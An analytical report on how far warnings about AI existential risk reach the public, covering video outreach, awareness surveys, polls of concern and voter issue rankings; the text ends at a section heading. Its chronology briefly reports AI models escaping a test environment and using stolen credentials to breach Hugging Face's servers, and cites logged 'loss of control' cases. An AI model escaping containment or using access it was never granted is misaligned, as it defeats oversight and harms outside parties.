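# Public Attention to AI Existential Risk: Who Hears the Warnings, and Through Whose Channels

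## What it means for a warning about AI to reach the public

AI existential risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes human extinction or permanently takes control of the future from people. Those who warn of it argue that companies are building systems nobody fully understands or knows how to control. They say people might have no way to stop such a system if it became more capable than them and pursued goals its makers had not intended. *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), a Washington Post story republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that most experts in universities and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species. Others, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies today's systems, think the danger is real enough to warn about in public.

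Researchers were the first to give the warning. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Campaign groups took up the warning, among them the British nonprofit ControlAI, the Future of Life Institute, and PauseAI, which organises protests. For about a decade the movement's donors focused mostly on elites, spending hundreds of millions of dollars to get elite institutions to take the risk seriously. Paying for social media videos is a newer tactic. By April 2026 the Future of Life Institute had funded 30 such projects, and its application form listed a planned budget of $100,000 a month.

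Politicians became involved late. Senator Bernie Sanders met Yudkowsky and Soares in February 2026, and that spring he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez released a bill for a moratorium on data centers. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* (2026) described this new populism as falling short of what AI safety advocates had hoped for.

### From exposure to action

"Reaching" a person can mean anything from putting a video on their screen to getting them to join a protest march. There are six steps in that range, and researchers measure each one differently.

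| Step | What the person does | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Has the message in front of them | Views, or reach where anyone can work it out |
| Noticing | Watches or reads enough to take in the claim | Minutes watched |
| Memory | Can bring it up later without help | Unprompted awareness |
| Belief | Thinks the claim true, or likely enough to worry about | Prompted concern |
| Priority | Puts it above other issues | Rankings, such as the top two issues when voting |
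| Action | Writes to a politician, marches, gives money | Emails, turnout, donations |

A view count is the number of times a platform records a post or video being shown or started. Reach is the number of different people who saw or heard the message at least once, which is always smaller, sometimes by a lot. In *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (2025), Michaël Trazzi, who makes such videos, describes how he encountered *AI 2027*, a much-discussed scenario of where AI is heading. He first heard a podcast interview with two of its writers, then went through the text and its audio version, then two different YouTube videos, and finally the interviews he was cutting into clips. Platforms would have logged several views of "AI risk content" for one person who already knew the subject. From talking to viewers, he has the impression that people who watch this material on YouTube tend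 to subscribe to all the channels that make it, so adding the channels' views together counts many of the same people repeatedly.

People who start a video also tend to watch only part of it. *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen, 2025), which estimates what donors get for their money, assumes that the average viewer watches about a third of a video. Trazzi replied that the average for his own most-viewed podcasts is 12 percent. For a two-hour interview, that is about 14 minutes, and the viewer may well have left before anyone mentioned extinction.

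Surveys need to distinguish between remembering a warning and believing it. Unprompted awareness is the share of people who name AI when asked what could cause human extinction. Prompted concern is the share who, when asked directly about extinction from AI, say they are worried or think it likely. Someone who has never come across the warning can still find it alarming when an interviewer describes it, so prompted concern can be high even when the public has heard almost nothing about the risk.

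People can also know the argument well and not accept it. Hank Green, one of the best-known science presenters on YouTube, has run an episode sponsored by ControlAI and has interviewed one of the people who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yet he told the Post in a statement that he leans towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us. His viewers could likewise hear the argument and remain unpersuaded. Even people who accept it may worry more about other things. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans working on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk last among its worries about AI.

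The clearest evidence on the final step comes from two videos that Trazzi compared. In May 2025 a little-known channel called Siliconversations published a video made solely to get viewers to email their representatives, using a tool built by ControlAI. It had at most 80,000 views and led to more than 2,000 emails, or at least one for every 40 views. A polished film that ControlAI made with the channel Rational Animations had 1.4 million views, which at the same rate would have produced about 35,000 emails. Trazzi believes, from talking to people at both organisations, that it produced many fewer than the small video did. This is hearsay about one pair of videos, and their audiences may have differed. Still, a gap that large is hard to explain by audience alone, and the obvious difference is that the small video did little besides ask viewers to send emails.

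Some readers objected to the Abramovitch and Chen analysis on these grounds. Martin Percy pointed out that YouTube provides no data on whether viewers understood a video, changed their minds or did anything afterwards. Lucia, another commenter, wanted the calculation to extend beyond viewing to some change in the world.

People do not always take these steps in order, and some act without believing the warning. The Future of Life Institute's head of communications listed Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Sanders among the public figures who had endorsed a shared declaration on AI policy. The Post noted that such allies do not necessarily share the movement's most extreme fears. Someone who signs a declaration or joins a protest may be angry about jobs or about a data center next to a school.

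### Four kinds of channel

Who carries a message affects what one can conclude from the size of its audience. An advocacy group's own channel is an account, site, newsletter or video channel that the group or its staff run. Examples are ControlAI's YouTube page and AI in Context, which staff at the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours produce. A funded channel is owned and run by a creator but depends on money from AI safety donors. A paid placement is a sponsored item on a channel whose audience came for something else, like the episode of Green's *SciShow* that ControlAI paid for. An independent channel is a news outlet, podcast, entertainer or politician that carries the message without taking money for it. One person can fall into two categories, as Green does, because he also interviewed the book's author for his personal channel without a sponsor.

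Funded channels are the hardest to classify in practice. Rational Animations, which makes animated explainers, told Abramovitch and Chen that it had received about $4.4 million in grants. Its film with ControlAI has 1.4 million views, while ControlAI's own YouTube page collected just over 8,000 for all its videos in 2025 and the first months of 2026, according to the Post's story in the Inquirer. More than 99 percent of these combined views came from outside the movement if Rational Animations counts as independent because no campaign group runs it, but none did if it counts as an own channel because the movement's donors pay for it. Anyone who reports a single total for "independent" audiences has made this choice, usually without mentioning it, so funded channels need their own category.

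Even with four categories, some cases are hard to classify. Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* (2026) described a bootcamp in Berkeley where nearly 60 creators lived rent-free through July 2026, partly at MIRI's expense, on condition that they posted a short video every day about anything they liked. One of them, Avalon Warren, has more than 1.3 million followers, whom she had won with posts about hair, makeup and fashion. Towards the end of her stay she posted about an AI security breach. Her channel looks funded because the movement had housed her for a month, though nobody had paid for that post. It also looks independent, because her followers had not come for AI.

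Her case also shows a limit of the whole scheme, which sorts channels by who speaks and who pays but not by who listens. The podcast *Cognitive Revolution* earns substantial revenue from sponsors and would count as independent on most tests. But its audience count is distorted by self-selection, because people who choose a long podcast about AI were already interested in AI. Campaigners would like to show that they reach a non-specialist audience, meaning people who do not work on AI and did not already follow the debate about its risks. A paid placement on a general science show probably comes closer to reaching such people than an independent podcast for programmers.

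### The dispute over the small circle

Many of the harshest critics of the movement's outreach believe its warning. Thane Ruthenis wrote in *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better* (2025) that advocates had so far addressed AI researchers, American policymakers, and people online who already had an interest or some expertise. He thought advocates had already convinced nearly everyone in those groups whom they ever would. He considered the general public a separate, much larger population that was "largely unaware", and said most of them took AI to be a chatbot running on handwritten code. He wanted advocates to reach them through comedians, newspapers, and podcasts that his typical reader would not listen to.

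Gabriel Alfour, who devised ControlAI's campaign plan, makes a similar argument in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (2026). Alfour argues that most laypeople and policymakers have never heard of extinction risk, and that policy organisations mistakenly treat persuasion as the main obstacle.

A related complaint is that the people who turn up are mostly insiders. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) described a protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026. It drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white, with placards that took some inside knowledge to understand. The article concluded that the field was mostly talking to itself, and attributed this to a deliberate choice by insiders, who for years had feared that public attention would set off the race to build superintelligence that they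 hoped to prevent. *The bottleneck is political will not research* (2026) reports that, of 1,534 written submissions to the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI, one used the word "takeover" and fewer than 1 percent mentioned existential risk explicitly. These figures are striking because the submissions came from organisations that care enough about AI to write to the UN about it. They are weaker evidence that those organisations don't know the argument, since a group can know it and prefer to write about something else.

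Even the new creators may not reach a wider audience. CJ the X, a video essayist who mentored at the July bootcamp, told Transformer that such a program may only ever reach people who already agree with its founders if it lacks the kind of moral argument that moves the left or the right.

The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory disagreed in a reply to Ruthenis's post. His nonprofit has tried to inform the public since 2021 and had placed about 40 pieces in the media across six countries. He wrote that some of Yudkowsky's posts and some of the podcaster Lex Fridman's interviews on the subject have had millions of views, and "that's not a bubble anymore". Journalists also read X, so a post there can reach more people than its view count shows. He also pointed to events that nearly all news media had reported, such as the open letters of 2023, and to Hinton, who made news just by raising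 his estimate of the danger from 10 percent to between 10 and 20 percent.

The two sides are partly counting different things. Millions of views show that the warning reached more than a few thousand forum readers, but the audience could still be several million people who already enjoyed long conversations about technology, which is roughly the audience one would expect for Fridman. News coverage is better evidence for the reply, because people see headlines without looking for them. Low protest turnout is weak evidence that the warning hasn't reached the public. Most people who hear of a cause never march for it, so a movement with few ordinary members could still have a large audience.

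The disagreement over how many people have heard the warning often gets mixed up with a separate one over whether the movement should want ordinary members. On the second question, the commentator Anton Leicht rejects building a popular movement at all. He told Transformer that he sees a huge gap in understanding between insiders and everyone else, but he fears that a movement that took on everyone's concerns would end up dropping the issue of extinction.

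### Chronology, 2023 to 2026

Public attention to AI existential risk has come in bursts. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most advanced AI systems. A week later Yudkowsky argued in *Time* for shutting development down. In early May Hinton left Google to warn about AI, and on 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a statement on extinction risk signed by Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Public interest rose sharply that spring and then fell, and in the quieter period that followed, campaigners began to court video creators. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models, during a test of their hacking abilities, had escaped a supposedly isolated environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Soares called it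 a warning shot, as Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien reported in *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026). The Loss of Control Observatory, a British monitoring project, logged more than 300 cases that month of AI systems escaping their users' control, almost double the June figure, according to The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026). The project relies on posts on X, so the rise may partly reflect more people watching for such cases. In September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, which CBS News covered in *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* (2026). The researcher Jacob Coxon also resigned from Anthropic that month with a public warning, which TechSpot covered in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026).

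## Surveys of awareness and worry

Pollsters measure unprompted awareness with open questions and prompted concern with leading questions that name AI. The open questions give far lower figures, so campaigners can quote those to argue that nobody has heard the warning, or quote answers to the leading questions to argue that the public is alarmed.

Two surveys give an idea of how much more often Britons choose AI from a list of extinction risks than name it unprompted. Between 31 July and 2 August 2024, Rethink Priorities, which does research for charitable funders, asked 1,452 adults in Britain to list the three things they thought most likely to lead to human extinction in the next 100 years. After weighting the answers to match the adult population, it estimated that 9 percent of Britons would name AI. When the polling firm YouGov asked Britons in 2023 to choose up to three causes from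 a list, about 17 percent chose AI.

The list did not raise every figure. Climate change got 58 percent in the open question and 38 percent from the list, and pandemics and asteroids also did worse when people only had to tick a box. Rethink Priorities suggests that this is partly because nearly everyone in its own survey gave three answers, while most people in YouGov's seem to have ticked two. That should have pulled AI down as well, yet AI nearly doubled. (Nuclear war rose too, from 42 to 55 percent, but many people answering in their own words wrote only "war", which Rethink Priorities counted separately.)

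Rethink Priorities offers two guesses about why AI gained. People may not think of AI unprompted but find the idea plausible once they see it on a list, or they may think of it but leave it out because it sounds silly, until a pollster makes it an acceptable answer. If the first guess is right, campaigners' warnings have not reached these people or they have not remembered them; if the second is right, they heard the warnings some time ago and are embarrassed to repeat them.

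### Naming a cause without help

The nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory has asked US residents an open question five times since December 2022. Respondents list, "in order of probability", three events they believe could cause human extinction within the next 100 years. The nonprofit recruits 300 adult US residents who speak fluent English through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies. A person counts as aware if any answer mentions AI or something close to it, such as "robots" or "computers", but "technology" does not count.

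| Survey | Named AI | Margin of error | Change since previous survey | Margin on the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | ±2.9 points | – | – |
| April 2023 | 12% | ±3.7 | +5 points | ±4.7 points |
| April 2024 | 15% | ±4.0 | +3 | ±5.5 |
| December 2025 | 24% | ±4.8 | +9 | ±6.3 |
| Summer 2026 | 34% | ±5.4 | +10 | ±7.2 |

The margin of error for a random sample is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of people who gave an answer and n is the number of people asked. For the latest survey that is 1.96 × √(0.34 × 0.66 / 300), or about 5.4 percentage points either way. For December 2025 it is 4.8 points. The margin on the difference between the two surveys is √(4.8² + 5.4²), or 7.2 points, and the rise was 10. About 72 people out of 300 named AI in December and about 102 did in the summer, a gap that chance alone would produce less than one time in a hundred. The two surveys'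 ranges do overlap slightly, since December's reaches up to 28.8% and the summer's down to 28.6%, but requiring no overlap is too strict a test, because chance could explain the rise only if both samples were off by nearly their full margins in opposite directions.

The figure rose 3 points between April 2023 and April 2024, but the same calculation gives a margin of 5.5 points, so awareness may not have grown at all in the year after the open letters. The Observatory also suggests, more tentatively, that awareness has been rising faster in 2026 than in the previous two years, at more than a point a month compared with roughly half a point, and perhaps as fast as after ChatGPT came out. Each of those rates is based on only two small surveys, and the uncertainty is wide enough that the pace may not have changed.

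The margin of error assumes that the 300 participants were drawn at random from the American public, but they came from Prolific, a website where people answer questions for money. They probably spend more time online than most Americans and have had more to do with AI. The margin covers only chance variation among Prolific users, so a larger sample from the site would shrink it without making the participants more typical. The 34 percent therefore cannot stand for a third of the country. Otto, who wrote up the surveys for the Observatory, said that both the 24 and the 34 percent mean little by themselves and that some participants do not take the questions seriously.

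A survey with better sampling suggests who might be missing. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, draws on a panel that the center built by random selection. In June and July 2026, 21 percent of its respondents had not used AI in the past month, and nearly half of those non-users had heard little or nothing about AI. Such people are unlikely to be found on a website for paid online studies. Weighting only partly helps. Rethink Priorities also recruited through Prolific and then adjusted for age, education, region and vote, but these adjustments don't correct for whatever makes some people more likely to sign up.

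Weighting also widens the margin of error. Annenberg's margin is 3.5 points, compared with 2.7 under the simple formula. If the Observatory had weighted its samples and lost as much precision, the margin on the latest change would be about 9.3 points rather than 7.2, and a rise of 10 points would only just exceed it.

The trend is more reliable than the level, because Prolific users presumably differed from other Americans in the same ways in 2022. But if they have taken up AI faster than other Americans since then, the series exaggerates how quickly awareness has spread.

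Calling the result "awareness" is also a problem because the question asks what people believe could cause extinction. Someone who knows the argument well and thinks it silly would list other things, and the Observatory would count that person as unaware. It would do the same with someone who takes AI seriously but puts nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic ahead of it, since respondents can give only three answers. This limit also means AI's share can rise because fewer people think of some other threat. Rethink Priorities ran into this in Britain, where voters for one party named AI unusually often, possibly just because few of them named climate change.

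People can also name AI without having heard the warning. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how to talk to the public about AI, cites *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* as images people already have of machines taking over. Since "robots" counts as an answer, some of the 7 percent in December 2022 may have been thinking of films. Films cannot easily explain why the figure then rose nearly fivefold, since *The Terminator* was just as famous in 2022. The Observatory guesses that the latest jump came from faster progress in AI and what it calls the "rogue AI summer" of 2026, with the press attention that came with it.

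### Asking about the danger by name

In September 2026, the month Coxon resigned and OpenAI made further disclosures, three national polls asked Americans about the danger of AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. A poll for Politico asked how big a chance there was that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) asked about the worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

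Others had asked similar questions in the preceding year or so. *People worry AI could dominate humans*, by the survey firm Verasight, measured that worry. In a Yahoo/YouGov poll covered by the technology site Android Central, people rated how likely AI was to destroy humanity. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a poll by the magazine The Argument on how likely extinction was. The circulating wording of the Politico result comes from Goddard (2026), who quotes Politico's own summary in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*.

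| Poll | When | Who answered | What the question put to them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | 30 July–4 August 2025 | 1,509 US adults | Concern about "AI dominating humans" | 69% concerned |
| Yahoo/YouGov, in Android Central | Late October 2025 | Americans | Likelihood that "AI will destroy humanity" | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| The Argument, in Jain | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Likelihood that humanity goes extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
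| Politico, in Goddard | September 2026 | Over 2,000 US adults | Chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% moderate or higher |
| CBS News | Published 18 September 2026 | Americans | Worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most worry |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September 2026 | US adults | Concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 73% concerned |

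None of the three September polls supports the claim that about two thirds of Americans expect AI to kill everyone. Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were about something that "could potentially" happen. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2 percent can reasonably be somewhat concerned, since everyone's life is at stake. Politico asked people to judge the odds, but left them to interpret "moderate." The CBS poll measured worry about harm to people, which an AI system could cause without wiping everyone out, for example by breaking into a hospital's computers.

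Quinnipiac's 73 percent combines 38 percent who were "very concerned" and 35 percent who were "somewhat" concerned, and the poll's other answers make it harder to interpret. When asked which worried them more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose AI agents acting by themselves. Some of those who see a threat to human survival may therefore be picturing a terrorist or a government with a powerful tool, which is a different danger from the one Yudkowsky and Soares warn about. In March, Quinnipiac had also asked how concerned people were about AI in general. 80 percent were concerned, and again 38 percent were very concerned. This could be a coincidence, but it could also happen if many people answer any alarming question about AI according to their general mood about AI.

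Journalists then reworded the results. Politico's summary, as Goddard quotes it, was that 63 percent said there is "a real possibility" that AI could destroy humanity. The Common Dreams headline, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), presented an estimate of likelihood as fear. Landymore (2026) described the question accurately in the text, but used an even stronger word in the headline, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. The same article gives a more informative breakdown, in which only 17 percent were "almost certain" that AI could wipe people out and 22 percent saw a very small risk or none. About 46 percent of Americans therefore chose an answer between moderate and almost certain, and it is hard to know how many of them had thought about the matter before the interview.

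Public judgements about whether AI is likely to wipe out humanity are unstable across polls. The Argument found that 27 percent thought extinction from AI was likely, while Yahoo/YouGov had found 53 percent for destruction of humanity seven months earlier. Sampling error cannot explain a 26-point gap. Registered voters differ somewhat from the whole public, but the surrounding questions may matter more. Yahoo/YouGov had people rate several predictions about AI, and 63 percent said it was likely to become so advanced that humans could no longer control it. Someone who has agreed with that needs to assume little more to agree that AI will destroy humanity. "Extinct" is also more exact than "destroy", which people can take to mean the ruin of society or of what they value in it.

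Numerical estimates can also give different impressions of public opinion, depending on how they are summarised. In an earlier American survey, Rethink Priorities asked people to estimate the probability that AI would cause human extinction before 2100. The most common answer was about 1 percent, and the median was about 15 percent. A campaigner could truthfully report that half the public puts the chance at about one in seven or higher, and a sceptic that the most common answer is only about 1 percent.

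The answer options also affect results. Verasight let people say they were extremely, very, somewhat or not at all concerned about AI dominating humans. Three of those four answers count as concerned, so even people with a mild worry were included in the 69 percent who were concerned; 28 percent chose "somewhat". Quinnipiac offered two worried answers and two unworried ones, which is fairer, and 73 percent still chose a worried answer.

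Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent surveys of general attitudes to AI and found that many people choose a middle answer if there is one. In a Pew Research Center survey, 37 percent did. Quinnipiac asked in September whether AI would do more good than harm in people's day-to-day lives, with no middle option, and 34 percent said more good. Gallup (2026) let people say that AI does equal amounts of both, and 52 percent chose that answer, while 9 percent said more good. The questions differ in other ways, but the missing middle option is probably the main reason that optimists are nearly four times as common in the Quinnipiac poll. None of the questions about extinction in the table has an obvious middle answer. People probably use "somewhat concerned" and "moderate" as middle answers, and the headline figure counts both as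 worry.

Some survey questions assume a condition that respondents may not expect. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the issue, reported that half of Americans consider advanced AI very likely to do people serious harm "if developed without proper safeguards". Someone who expects those safeguards can agree and still feel calm. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that about 8 in 10 adults in an Associated Press-NORC poll called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Hardly anyone has a reason to call that unimportant. Nearly as many wanted the government to protect the workforce, and a truck driver interviewed for the article said his main concern was people losing their jobs, including him.

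Roser also found that more people were negative about AI than positive in all five surveys, however the pollster worded the question. Verasight, Quinnipiac and Politico, using different wordings and polling a year apart, all found that more than six in ten Americans express worry about AI and humanity's future, or see a real chance of disaster, when asked. A public that found the idea absurd would be unlikely to give these answers unless the questions were very slanted.

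But prompted concern has barely changed while unprompted mentions of AI have risen a lot. Verasight found 69 percent concerned in the summer of 2025, and Quinnipiac found 73 percent after the heavily reported incidents of 2026, a difference small enough that question wording could explain it. In the Observatory's surveys, the share who named AI themselves rose from 15 percent in April 2024 to 24 percent at the end of 2025, and later to 34 percent. So most Americans were ready to worry about the danger when asked, even while most did not bring it up themselves. A high prompted figure is therefore weak evidence that a warning has reached anyone. This fits the first of Rethink Priorities' guesses, that people find the danger plausible as soon as somebody mentions it.

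Prompted questions are still useful for tracking short-term changes, provided the pollster repeats the same wording. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported growing concern in the US, based on interviews from 18 to 21 September, and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry in Britain after a week of public warnings. However, Quinnipiac found that the share of Americans who expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives had hardly changed between March and September. Warnings about existential risk can apparently make people more anxious about AI without changing how they expect it to affect their daily lives.

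### How much people have heard

The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked adults, "How much, if anything, have you heard, read, or seen about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?" It surveyed 1,330 people between 17 February and 20 March 2026 and 1,320 between 16 June and 19 July, with 1,241 taking part both times.

| Heard, read or seen | February–March 2026 | June–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 27% | 23% |
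| A lot | 18% | 20% |
| A moderate amount | 34% | 34% |
| A little | 18% | 19% |
| Nothing at all | 4% | 5% |
| At least a moderate amount | 78% | 76% |

An analyst at the Annenberg Public Policy Center said of the first wave that "Americans are paying attention to AI," but people can hear a great deal about AI without hearing that it could cause human extinction. They may hear about it from an employer who wants everyone to use it, or from a neighbour who is fighting a data center. Annenberg also asked what effect AI would have in 13 areas, including medical research, electricity bills, children's safety online and competition with China, but did not ask about human survival. The 78 percent is at best an upper limit on how many people could have come across the warning in any detail, and the true number could be far lower.

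Between Annenberg's two waves, the share who had heard at least a moderate amount about AI went from 78 to 76 percent, a difference within the 3.5-point margin of error. Over roughly the same months, the Observatory's figure for people naming AI as a cause of extinction rose by 10 points. If both are right, the rise must have come from a change in what people heard about AI or how seriously they took it, rather than from hearing more about it overall. However, Annenberg's second wave ended on 19 July, before the coverage of August and September, some of which may be reflected in the Observatory's latest survey.

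Opinion can move while reported exposure stays the same. Between the same two waves, opposition to new data centers in people's own area rose from 49 to 61 percent, a large shift for four months. People had evidently encountered some argument or news about data centers that the general question did not capture.

One problem is that people are estimating their own exposure, and "a moderate amount" has no fixed meaning. Annenberg compared each person's summer answer with their spring answer and found a correlation of 0.56, where 1 would mean the two sets of answers lined up perfectly. The correlation for how often people used AI was 0.66. Some people whose answers changed had really heard more or less than before, but many had probably just chosen an adjacent option.

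The differences between groups are more dependable because they are large. In the summer wave, 91 percent of heavy AI users had heard at least a moderate amount, compared with 53 percent of people who had not used AI in the past month. The figure was 89 percent among adults under 30 and 69 percent among those 65 and over. Gallup found that familiarity with AI rose in every age group in 2026, which is compatible with Annenberg's flat line because Gallup compared years and Annenberg compared seasons. If warnings about extinction travel through the same media as other AI news, older people and non-users are the most likely to have missed them, though Annenberg's question cannot confirm this.

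### The reported fall in concern about losing control

According to a second-hand account, the Seismic Foundation found that concern about loss of control over AI fell from 67 percent to 36 percent in two years, which seems to contradict the polls of 2026. If the account is accurate, the public became much less worried about the central part of the warning while campaigners were spending more to spread it.

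Two of the foundation's own researchers, Trippenbach and Scala, have described something quite different. In November 2025, they and two colleagues from elsewhere wrote that concern about loss-of-control scenarios was "holding steady", with around 60 percent of people saying they were concerned. One of their sources was the foundation's own report, which Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) announced in July 2025. For that report, Trippenbach and colleagues interviewed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland in June 2025. Other American polls from that year are much nearer to 60 percent than to 36, including Verasight's 69 percent for AI dominating humans and Yahoo/YouGov's 63 percent for AI becoming impossible to control.

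A 31-point drop in two years would be extraordinary for any public attitude, so the two figures probably measure different things. The 67 percent may include everyone who expressed concern, and the 36 percent only those who were strongly concerned. In Verasight's 2025 survey, for example, 41 percent were extremely or very concerned about AI dominating humans, and 69 percent were at least somewhat concerned. Treating those two figures as the same measure would create a false drop of 28 points within a single survey. The gap could also come from the countries surveyed, since an average across five countries need not match an earlier figure for the United States alone.

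"Loss of control" is also ambiguous. AI safety researchers use it to mean a system that people can no longer correct or switch off. In June 2026 Verasight asked 1,690 people whether they worried about "losing control over decisions that affect my life due to AI", and 48 percent agreed. That is a worry about an algorithm turning down a loan or a job application. A poll that used the phrase without explaining it would count both kinds of worry, while a later poll that explained it would count only one.

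The fall from 67 to 36 percent should not count as evidence against the Quinnipiac or Politico polls without the wording and dates of both questions. Even if the drop were real and ended with the June 2025 survey, it would have come before the escaped models and resignations of 2026, so the later polls could still be right about how people felt in September 2026.

The foundation's published survey does contain less dramatic evidence that the warning had not caught on by mid-2025. Only 31 percent of respondents were confident that AI would benefit humanity, and women and people on lower incomes worried more than others about its negative effects. Trippenbach and colleagues saw this as part of a wider grievance, in which people who feel that the system works against them see AI as another part of it. They found "no strong evidence" that concern about existential risks was growing. In the Observatory's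 survey of December 2025, a month after their paper, 24 percent of Americans named AI, up from 15 percent in April 2024. Trippenbach and colleagues relied mainly on questions that mention the danger explicitly, and they were probably right about the responses to those questions.

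## How voters rank the issue, and how supporters of the parties differ

Most American voters who expect AI to wipe out humanity do not treat AI as a leading political issue. In The Argument's poll, 27 percent of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6 percent put AI among their two most important issues. According to Jain, who directs the magazine's political data, 25 percent of all voters thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two. They make up about 93 percent of the voters who thought extinction was likely.

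Most of the voters who ranked AI among their top two issues did not think extinction likely. If 27 percent of voters thought it likely and 25 percent thought so without ranking AI, about 2 percent did both, which is a third of the 6 percent who ranked AI. Some of the others may have worried about a small chance of extinction, but many presumably had jobs or electricity bills in mind. About 7 percent of those who thought extinction likely ranked AI, compared with 5 or 6 percent of other voters, so the belief made little difference. Rounding makes such small shares uncertain. At most, those who thought extinction likely might be twice as likely as others to rank AI, and about nine in ten would still leave it out.

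The answers don't support The Argument's headline that these voters "don't care". Respondents could choose only two issues, and some may rank AI third. Someone who expects extinction in the 2080s can sensibly vote on this year's rent. Others may see no candidate who would act on the risk. In the Pew Research Center's *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*, Daniller, Cerda and colleagues (2026) asked 3,554 adults which party they agreed with in 12 policy areas. On AI, 22 percent chose the Democrats, 23 percent the Republicans and 51 percent neither. The next highest share for "neither" was 33 percent, on the budget deficit.

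Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical until people see AI affecting their own lives. In the same poll, voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two already most exposed to AI. Jain compared the issue to abortion, where polls gave little sign of how badly Republicans would suffer until the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the results with him, feared that only a crisis would make voters care more about AI.

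This works better for jobs than for extinction, because a voter can watch a neighbour lose a job to AI but cannot experience extinction on a small scale. The closest equivalent is probably an incident like the escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026. The Argument conducted its poll before that incident, and the magazine would have to repeat the question to show whether such incidents move AI up the list.

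### Issue rankings in the election year

Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis*, a set of slides from early 2026, ranked AI 29th out of 39 issues but reported that its importance had risen more than any other issue's over the previous year. AI started near the bottom, so it had plenty of room to rise.

AI did not lead any ranking in the autumn either. Inflation had been the public's top issue for four years, and the share of Americans naming it reached a new high in October, according to YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans' top issue* (2026). Gallup's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) found that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran ranked highest. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) collected figures for AI and data centers from an Associated Press-NORC poll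 and from Gallup. After the vote on 3 November, CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported exit polls. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reported a figure from the Republican polling firm Cygnal, taken from a webinar where the firm's founder, Brent Buchanan, spoke.

| Poll | When in 2026 | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
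| The Argument, in Jain | 29 May–3 June | Chose their top two issues | AI: 6% |
| Pew, in Daniller and colleagues | 6–12 July | Named the one issue they most wanted candidates to discuss | AI: under 4% |
| Gallup, in EconoTimes | 1–19 October | Rated how important an issue was to their vote | Data center construction: 30% "extremely important" |
| AP-NORC, in EconoTimes | 8–12 October | Said which issues were among the most important to their vote | AI: 35% |
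| CBS News | November midterms | Said how much of a factor an issue was in their vote | Data centers: a major factor for over half |
| Cygnal, in Mills | After the election | Said what drove their vote | AI: 1%, the lowest of the options |

The results range from 1 percent to more than half, mainly because the polls differ in how many issues people could choose. Few people choose AI when they have to pick one or two issues. Far more do when they can say yes to several, but AI still trails other issues. In the AP-NORC poll, 35 percent counted AI among the most important issues, compared with 85 percent for the economy, 84 percent for the cost of living, 69 percent for health care and 64 percent for the Iran war. Cygnal's 1 percent is also compatible with the exit polls, because a voter can dislike a data center planned nearby, weigh that when voting, and still choose a candidate because of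 grocery prices.

Some of these questions were about data centers and the others about AI in general. None listed extinction as a separate issue. The share of voters who gave priority to extinction must therefore be smaller than the share who gave priority to AI, and when people could choose only one or two issues, at most 6 percent chose AI.

### What pushed AI up the list

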